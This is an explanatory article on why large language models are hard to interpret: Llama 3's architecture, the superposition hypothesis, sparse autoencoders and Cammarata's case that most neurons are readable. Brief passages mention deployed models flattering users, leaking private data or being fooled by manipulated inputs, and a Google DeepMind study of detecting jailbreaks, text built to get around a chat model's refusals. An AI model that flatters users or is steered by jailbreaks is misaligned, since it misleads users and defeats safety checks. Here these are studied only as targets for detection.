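# Why large language models are hard to interpret after pretraining and instruction tuning, and what their opacity risks in production

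## How a chat model is made and what interpreting it means

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which are built in two steps. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In instruction tuning, which many call post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant by training it further on example answers, preferences and graded tasks.

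Nobody writes the rules the finished assistant follows. Training produces whatever rules there are by adjusting billions of numbers. The makers can measure what the assistant does but can explain only fragments of why, and this gap is the model's opacity. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares this to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds but has no idea how the plant works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn how the model works by studying the network's internal parts.

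### From text to the next token

Meta's Llama 3 models are a convenient example because Meta published their dimensions and their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the models use a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 text fragments, or tokens. An English token averages 3.94 characters, so a short word is often one token and a long word is often several.

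In the smallest of these models, which has 8 billion parameters, the network looks up a list of 4,096 numbers for each incoming token. This list is the start of the token's residual stream. The stream then passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds to it twice, once from a step called attention and once from a feed-forward step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream as a running sum:

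r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) is what attention added, and m(i) is what the feed-forward step added. A layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

Attention is the only step that carries information from one token to another. To continue "The capital of France is", the network has to move information from the stream at "France" to the stream at "is". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) gives the standard formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. Each token produces a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V), each a list of d numbers. The network compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions.

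The feed-forward step works on each token separately, and it consists of neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the type that Llama and most recent open models use. Each neuron has three fixed lists of weights: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. If x is the token's residual stream (after a rescaling), the neuron computes

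activation = Swish(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds activation × w to the stream. The product g·x is large when the stream points in the same direction as the gate vector. Swish is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost alone and squeezes large negative ones to nearly nothing: Swish(5) is about 4.97 and Swish(−5) about −0.03. So the gate decides whether the neuron fires, and u·x decides how strongly and with which sign. With g·x = 5 and u·x = 2, the activation is about 9.9 and the neuron adds 9.9 copies of w. With u·x = −2 it subtracts 9.9 copies.

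Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a neuron whose gate responds when a verb should come next, and whose input and output vectors both represent the word "review". When a sentence calls for a verb and "review" is already a candidate, the neuron makes it a stronger one. When the sentence clearly needs something else, the neuron has almost no effect. Its activation varies with the text, but its output vector w is the same for every text.

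After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. A chat uses the same process on a longer text. Special markers separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's earlier answers, but the network receives them all as one sequence of tokens.

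### How training sets the numbers

The parameters start out random. For a text of T tokens, pretraining tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. That token adds 0.69 to the sum if its probability was one half, and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred. The training software calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats this over the whole corpus. The formula has no term for truth, helpfulness, or an internal layout that a person could follow.

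The Llama 3 corpus contained about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 75,000 years to finish it.

The pretrained model has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, like a list on a web page. Instruction tuning changes this, usually in three stages, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The second, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human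 feedback, developers train a separate reward model to imitate people's preferences and then tune the assistant to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on the pairs directly, without a reward model. In the third stage, reinforcement learning on graded tasks, the model attempts a problem, a fixed rule marks the attempt (for example, by checking a number against the known answer), and training makes successful attempts more likely.

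Few companies publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens that included very long documents. The three tuning stages came after that. On a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days to train before tuning and about nine days to tune, trial runs included. The main version, Olmo 3 Think, also learned to write out a reasoning trace before its final answer, as many current models do.

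Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, so the model had already been trained on some assistant-like text before tuning. A researcher who compares the model before and after tuning is therefore not comparing a pure text predictor with an assistant.

### Every number known, the behaviour unexplained

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, which makes 458,752 neurons. Each has three vectors of 4,096 weights, or 12,288 weights in all. The remaining parameters sit in attention and in the lists that translate tokens into numbers and back. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reprints the full configuration, so anyone can check the sum:

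| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 458,752 × 12,288 | 5.64 billion |
| Attention | 32 × 41,943,040 | 1.34 billion |
| Token lists, in and out | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1.05 billion |
| Total | | 8.03 billion |

Anyone who downloads the model can print every one of these numbers. They can also record every activation, which for the neurons means 458,752 values per token and some 459 million for a text of a thousand tokens. They can repeat the whole calculation and arrive at the same probabilities. In this sense there is nothing hidden in the model at all. (With a commercial model whose parameters stay private, only the company is in this position.)

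The list doesn't explain what the numbers are for. Someone who studied each neuron for one minute, eight hours a day, would finish after 956 days with a catalogue of parts, but not an account of how they work together. Any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, which gives about 102 billion pairs, before counting the links that attention makes between tokens. The strength of a direct link is easy to calculate because it is little more than the product of one neuron's output vector with another's gate or input vector. But a large result may mean nothing. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that two components can have a strong calculated link and never be active together on real text. The model described here is also small, while Meta's largest Llama 3 has 6.7 million neurons.

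Researchers have explained pieces of a chat model's behaviour. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has" because "secretaries" is plural. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control this kind of choice in Llama 3.1 8B. No one has a comparable explanation of how the model handles an angry customer or a question about drug doses.

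### Three things people mean by "interpret"

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) notes that the field's terms have no universally accepted definitions. It uses "explainability" for understanding why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for understanding how the system works inside. A hospital or a bank wants to know what the system will do next, which neither word quite covers. Keeping these aims apart helps because success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

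Explaining one output means finding which parts of the network produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced such questions through Llama 3.1 8B, found small sets of neurons that carried the intermediate step from city to state, and changed the answer by altering them. This explains how the model answered those prompts, but not necessarily others. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have seen models follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that look arbitrary.

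Describing an internal part means saying what makes it fire and what it contributes, across all texts. A description of when it fires can leave out what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant. The neuron adds the token "John" when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not include the name John, so it misses the one thing the two cases have in common.

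Predicting behaviour on inputs nobody has tried is harder, though some of it can be done without looking inside the model. Before training their largest model, Meta's engineers used the results of smaller ones to forecast its score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and their forecast was only slightly too low. But they forecast only an average, not which questions the model would get wrong. Research on neurons makes a different kind of prediction. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that a judge model given a written description of a neuron can tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Predicting when a neuron fires is still far from predicting what the assistant will tell a user.

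Interpretability researchers aimed for all of this from early on. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they hoped to take a network apart as a programmer takes apart compiled software. They hoped this would help explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

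Three methods are common in this work. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as whether the text is in French, from a model's activations. In ablation, researchers switch off part of the model, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, to see what the model does worse without it. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes.

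Each method can mislead. Naseem warns that a probe may find information the model never uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that probing and several other methods, including causal ones, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. After ablation, other parts of the network sometimes take over the removed part's job, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the part did nothing.

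### What researchers disagree about

Researchers disagree about why language models are opaque. According to the superposition view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so single neurons appear to mix several concepts, and researchers need a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are readable as they are. Other researchers attribute much of the opacity to companies that keep parameters and training data private and to corpora too large for anyone to read. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage of Olmo 3 partly so that others could trace its reasoning back to the text it came from.

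The other part is about how much the opacity matters and what would reduce it. Researchers disagree about whether a company must understand a model before relying on it or can settle for thorough testing, and about whether readable parts add up to an understood model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number of them, which is compatible with either answer to the second question. It is also unsettled whether anyone can read the effects of instruction tuning inside a model, and whether a model's written reasoning can replace inspection. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks to immediate safety work, in part because newer models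 do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The practical test is whether inspection would catch failures that ordinary testing misses, such as deployed models being fooled by manipulated inputs, leaking private data or flattering their users.

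## The view that concepts are packed into too few units

A single neuron in a language model often fires on unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Similarly, one neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Someone who sees that the language model's neuron has fired can't tell from that alone whether the text was Korean or a citation, and an explanation that involves hundreds of such neurons soon becomes unmanageable.

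The superposition hypothesis is the best-known account of where these neurons come from. A network represents properties of its input, such as "this text is in French", as internal features. Language has an enormous number of properties worth tracking, but a layer has a fixed number of neurons. The hypothesis holds that a layer learns to store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap slightly. Each neuron then takes part in many features, and each feature involves many neurons. If this is right, the network may represent distinct concepts clearly, but individual neurons are the wrong units for finding them.

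### Why overlap can be cheap

The hypothesis treats a list of 4,096 activations as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and each feature as a direction, or arrow, in that space. When a text is in French and about law, the activations contain some amount of the French arrow plus some amount of the law arrow. A later neuron can measure the amount of French by multiplying the activations with the French arrow, just as a gate vector picks out its own direction. The law content also affects this measurement unless the two arrows are perpendicular. Its effect is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular arrows and 1 for arrows that point the same way.

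A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular vectors, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A standard probability argument guarantees room for at least e^(dε²/4) vectors in d dimensions with no pairwise cosine larger than ε in absolute value. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is about 28,000 vectors. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this bound, to about 780 million, and allowing cosines up to 0.2 in the original space raises it to about 600 quadrillion.

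The arrangement does not need careful planning either. Two arrows drawn at random in d dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, which puts the angle within about one degree of perpendicular. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites a theorem that once there are many more arrows than dimensions, the largest cosine among them cannot fall much below 1/√d, however they are placed.

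Small leaks add up, though. If k unrelated features are active at full strength, their combined leak into another measurement is typically about √k/64. With 100 active features, it is about 0.16, which a later neuron can ignore by firing only above a threshold. With 4,096, it is 1, as large as the signal. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if most features are absent most of the time.

In language, features seem to occur rarely. Only 0.13 percent of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model were in Arabic script, so a feature for Arabic script would be inactive on the other 99.87 percent. If two unrelated features each occur on one token in a thousand, they occur together on one in a million. A network that gave each feature its own dimension would use up limited dimensions to avoid a very rare mistake.

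### Five features in two dimensions

None of this shows that training actually finds such an arrangement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested that on networks small enough to understand completely. Their input x is a list of n made-up feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to restore it:

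x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the arrow for one feature. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the error

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all features and inputs

where Iᵢ is the importance that the experimenters gave to feature i.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number of features it keeps depends on how sparse they are. If all the features are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it keeps all five, pointing toward the corners of a pentagon.

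Suppose each arrow in the pentagon is 1.2 units long and every offset is −0.45. When only the first feature is active, at full strength, its own entry comes to 1.44 − 0.45, or about 1. Its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, each get a leak of about 0.44, which the offset cancels. The other two get a negative leak, which ReLU removes. So the network restores the list almost perfectly from two numbers.

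When two features that are not neighbours are active together, the network outputs zero for both and about 0.44 for the inactive feature between them. This is a bad error, but at 90 percent sparsity two or more of the five features are active together on only 8 percent of inputs. At 80 percent sparsity this rises to 26 percent, and the network no longer represents the fifth feature.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without ReLU, which never used superposition because it had no way to remove the leaks. Language models have functions like ReLU between their layers and far more features to store than dimensions, so the conditions that produced the pentagon plausibly hold in them too. The toy result shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but not that it arises in language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

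Liu and colleagues have gone furthest in looking for superposition in real language models. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Each token's vector is its row in the matrix used to turn the final residual stream into probabilities. The average squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width, as their toy model of superposition predicted. The part of the loss that depends on width fell almost as fast, so doubling the width nearly halved it. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) adopts their conclusion that production models are in "strong superposition".

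The evidence supports a narrower claim than that phrase suggests. Llama 3's 128,256 token vectors share 4,096 dimensions, so they have to overlap, and randomly chosen vectors would show the same 1/d pattern, where d is the number of dimensions. The match with the loss is stronger evidence, but it concerns tokens at the network's output, not the concepts and neurons in the middle of the network that the dispute is about.

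### How a sparse autoencoder unpacks the features

Researchers who accept the hypothesis need to recover the arrows from the activations, without knowing how many there are or where they point. For this they use the sparse autoencoder, which is much simpler than the language model itself. They run the language model over a large amount of text and record its activations x at one place, giving one list of numbers per token. The autoencoder then turns each list into the strengths of a much larger set of candidate features:

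fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the pattern that feature i looks for, and cᵢ is an offset that keeps it silent when the match is weak. Next the autoencoder tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up one arrow dᵢ for each active feature:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

All these patterns, offsets and arrows start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them to reduce the following loss, averaged over the recorded tokens:

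|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the penalty for each feature is proportional to how strongly it is active. If λ is too low, the autoencoder can use so many features at once that the list explains nothing, and if it is too high, the list is short but rebuilds the activations badly. Nobody knows the correct λ, because nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are active. Newer designs such as TopK instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

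The result is a dictionary of feature directions without labels. Researchers or another language model label each feature by reading the passages on which it fires. The loss rewards reconstructing the activations accurately from few features. It doesn't measure whether the language model uses those features, so researchers test that separately by ablating a feature or steering with it.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

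Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, began with a single-layer language model with 512 neurons, about the simplest that nobody understood. They recorded 8 billion activations and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on them, concentrating on one with 4,096.

One of its features responds to Arabic script, which made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fired and 98 percent of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron matched it. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic among its top 20 passages, and just one of those passages was Arabic. The feature drew on at least 27 neurons. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the model was using it.

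To check whether such features were typical, one of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. This is strong evidence that the dictionary's features were easier to interpret than the model's neurons, though it comes from one person's judgement of 162 items.

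It is harder to say how much the dictionary left out. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's version, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit it had gained from the layer. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5 percent. The researchers warned against reading these figures as the share of the layer they had understood, because the remaining loss probably involved a long tail of rare features and some of the features they had found were not entirely clean.

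Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the network. The features they found were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One fired on many kinds of error in computer code but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Another fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it, though the autoencoders had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. For 82 percent of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features did not simply duplicate single neurons.

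| Features in the dictionary | Share that never fired on 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens gets its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought they had probably found orders of magnitude too few features, and that finding them all with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had. All three dictionaries also left part of the activations unexplained, though each accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance.

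### Whether the dictionaries contain the model's own features

The last column of the table points to a problem, because if Claude has "true" features, we should be able to say whether it has one for San Francisco or eleven. Bricken and colleagues, who had seen features split in the same way in their small model, conjectured that there is an ideal set of very specific features, many of which point in similar directions. On this view, a small dictionary merges neighbouring features into one, and a larger dictionary separates them.

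For example, the 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third seemed to fire at random until the researchers noticed that its strings decoded into ordinary text. So splitting a feature can reveal a distinction that the model makes. But the conjecture gives no way to tell when to stop splitting, and Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoder features are not basic units, since they change with the size of the dictionary.

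A more serious problem related to splitting is absorption, in which a general feature does not fire on inputs covered by a more specific one. Suppose a model has perpendicular arrows of length 1 for "animal" and "elephant", and every elephant also counts as an animal. An accurate dictionary would use both features on a text about elephants, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary with one combined arrow for elephants rebuilds the activations equally well with a penalty of only √2, about 1.41. Its "animal" feature then fires on dogs and cats but never on elephants, so the label would mislead anyone who relied on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar case, with two perpendicular features, to distinguish problems with sparse autoencoders from evidence about the superposition hypothesis. Absorption results from the sparsity penalty and can occur in a network without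 any superposition. It is therefore a flaw in sparse autoencoders and does not show whether the network they describe packs its features.

Two dictionaries of the same size may also disagree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but shouldn't be treated as a full list of what the model uses.

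Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) gave the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on an older model, GPT-2, and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs, treating two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any. Removing a modest number of stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

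They also found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of the space but divided it up differently, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper and both locate every point correctly. The disagreement is therefore much less of a problem for reconstructing the activations than for reading one unstable feature as a unit of the model's thinking, because there is no basis in the activations for choosing one division over another. The higher figure of 75 percent comes from a smaller model and a dictionary of 16,384 features, so it doesn't refute the result for Llama. A plausible label is weak evidence either way, since autoencoders trained on randomly initialised networks can also produce features with plausible labels.

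### Google DeepMind's test and the mood in 2026

By 2025 some researchers had shifted from asking whether the features were the true ones to asking whether they were useful. In March of that year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an attempt to detect harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, which are text designed to get around the model's refusals. The researchers trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a detector that used a few clean concepts to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better than one that could use anything in the activations.

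Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the activations, which was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature could not fit even the examples it had trained on. One with about 20 features fit those examples but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did significantly worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent.

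This result and similar disappointments elsewhere led the team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still saw some use for them, because the features had helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The team corrected the data before making the comparison.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test addressed the wrong claim. Even an autoencoder that split the activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield a better detector, because nothing guarantees that a few concepts generalise better than many. That is a fair point about the detectors, but it doesn't explain why the rebuilt activations had lost useful information. One of the DeepMind authors replied that they had based the decision on an accumulation of failures, and that good uses for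 a tool that worked should not be so hard to find. Another came to see autoencoders as something like clustering, which sorts data into groups that may be helpful without being uniquely correct. Marks largely agreed with that description.

Opinion in 2026 has settled near this more modest view. In *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The DeepMind results fit this well, since harmful intent was a known concept with thousands of labelled examples, while nobody had been looking for the stray brackets. It remains unclear whether methods that need less compute would make the same discoveries.

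Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, also found that partly suppressing autoencoder features controlled a concept more precisely than partly suppressing the original model's units. But the 2024 enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has gone. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, describes being told that the method doesn't work and considers this an overcorrection.

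### Other reasons a neuron can look mixed

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. The success of sparse autoencoders cannot show whether that explanation is correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that these methods can find readable features in a network that has no superposition, and that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues, who based their work on superposition, also wrote that the theory had not been tested much.

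Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by training models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules superposition out, but the neurons were still mixed. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to distinguish four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in the first two situations, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Pretraining minimizes this loss, so it favors the mixed neuron. Proposals to design superposition out of future models might therefore still leave their neurons unreadable.

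Even when a layer has enough neurons for all its features, the features may not line up with individual neurons. A layer that has to multiply two numbers p and q can use the identity pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4. Some of its neurons then respond to the sum and others to the difference, so someone who varies p and q one at a time will find that every neuron reacts to both. To separate these features, a researcher only needs to rotate the axes, not build a dictionary with more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes incidental polysemanticity, in which unrelated features end up on the same neuron by an accident of training even though there was room to keep them apart. It notes that a neuron's description can depend on which collection of texts the researchers searched.

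A neuron may only seem to mix concepts because the reader doesn't recognize what its inputs share. A neuron that tracked entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, would fire on passages about heating a gas and about two gases mixing, and a researcher who had never studied physics would probably call it polysemantic. The neuron for "John" in Llama 3.1 looks equally odd until someone notices that the password program and the Gospel writer share that name. Researchers can resolve cases like these by describing the neuron better.

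## The view that neurons are already readable

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that most neurons only appear to mix unrelated concepts. He had helped make the opposite case in 2020 by co-writing *Zoom In*, the paper that made Inception v1's cat-and-car neuron the standard example of polysemanticity. Cammarata now believes that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1, and that researchers can study most neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder.

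The two views disagree about what a network does when it has more features than neurons. On the superposition view, the features that share a neuron are grouped almost arbitrarily, so a researcher who knows that a neuron fires on cats knows almost nothing about what else it fires on. Cammarata thinks the network still groups related things, but more coarsely, so that one neuron covers every kind of car where a larger network would have a neuron for each. Such a neuron can respond to a wide range of inputs, but a patient researcher can work out what they have in common.

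### Two famous examples, reread

The older reading of the cat-and-car neuron relied on feature visualisation, in which software adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Leiphone (雷峰网) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, that Inception v1 had learned from so many pictures of cats and dogs that the software could raise almost any neuron's activation by adding whiskers and fur. The resulting images looked like animals even when the neuron had little to do with animals.

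Cammarata changed the method by keeping the artificial images close to the activation patterns that real photographs produce, and by also looking for the images that suppressed the neuron most. The neuron responded to V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the fronts of cars and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it.

The other example is a circuit that Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found in 2019. A car detector seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing "car" where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, as both dogs and cars often do in photographs. The researchers had published no other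 circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

These corrections remove the best-known evidence for superposition in image models, but they don't explain the mixed neurons that Bricken and colleagues found in a small language model.

### Retraining the image model

When researchers first studied the last layer of Inception v1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata says the architecture made the later layers overflow and weak tools made the overflow look worse. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He then judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable.

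The most direct challenge to superposition was an experiment on an early layer that detects curves, among other things. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the ten neurons. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a jumble of features. Instead, by Leiphone's account, all ten were interpretable, and each detected a more general feature than before. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

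This result and the toy network that stored five features in two dimensions can both be true. The toy network's features were unrelated by design, so it had no similar ones to merge, whereas curves at neighbouring angles are easy to merge. The toy network also used superposition only when most features were absent, and curves are much more common in photographs than Arabic script or base64 is in English text. The squeezed layer is good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not always make them mix unrelated features, but it is weaker evidence about a language model that has to track many rare and unrelated things.

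The retrained network's readability shows that the hard-to-read neurons in Inception v1 were avoidable, but a researcher inspecting a badly designed model still has to deal with such neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, another early image model, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's age too, but testing that would require retraining AlexNet.

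### How a neuron comes to respond to odd things

Some neurons respond to a strange assortment of inputs even in modern models. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds new inputs during training that are related to ones it already detects. In his clearest example, a language model neuron that at first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find no connection between the letters and the phrase, even though each step in its development was reasonable.

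According to Cammarata, the original Inception v1 design also fits this account. When he retrained it without the improvements, its deep layers were still messy, but the least readable neurons he could find responded to related inputs rather than a random mix.

A long enough chain can connect anything. Leiphone illustrates the idea with an imagined neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to animals found in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. If researchers are allowed to invent the intermediate steps afterwards, no neuron could count as an arbitrary mixture. The "iy" example is better because researchers observed the neuron during training. To establish the general claim, they would need to record such histories for many randomly chosen neurons and check that people couldn't construct equally convincing histories for shuffled inputs.

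Recursive generalization makes a neuron easier to describe, but someone who sees only that the "iy" neuron fired still cannot tell whether the text was about home repairs.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

The essay's main evidence about language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger open models, including Kimi K3.

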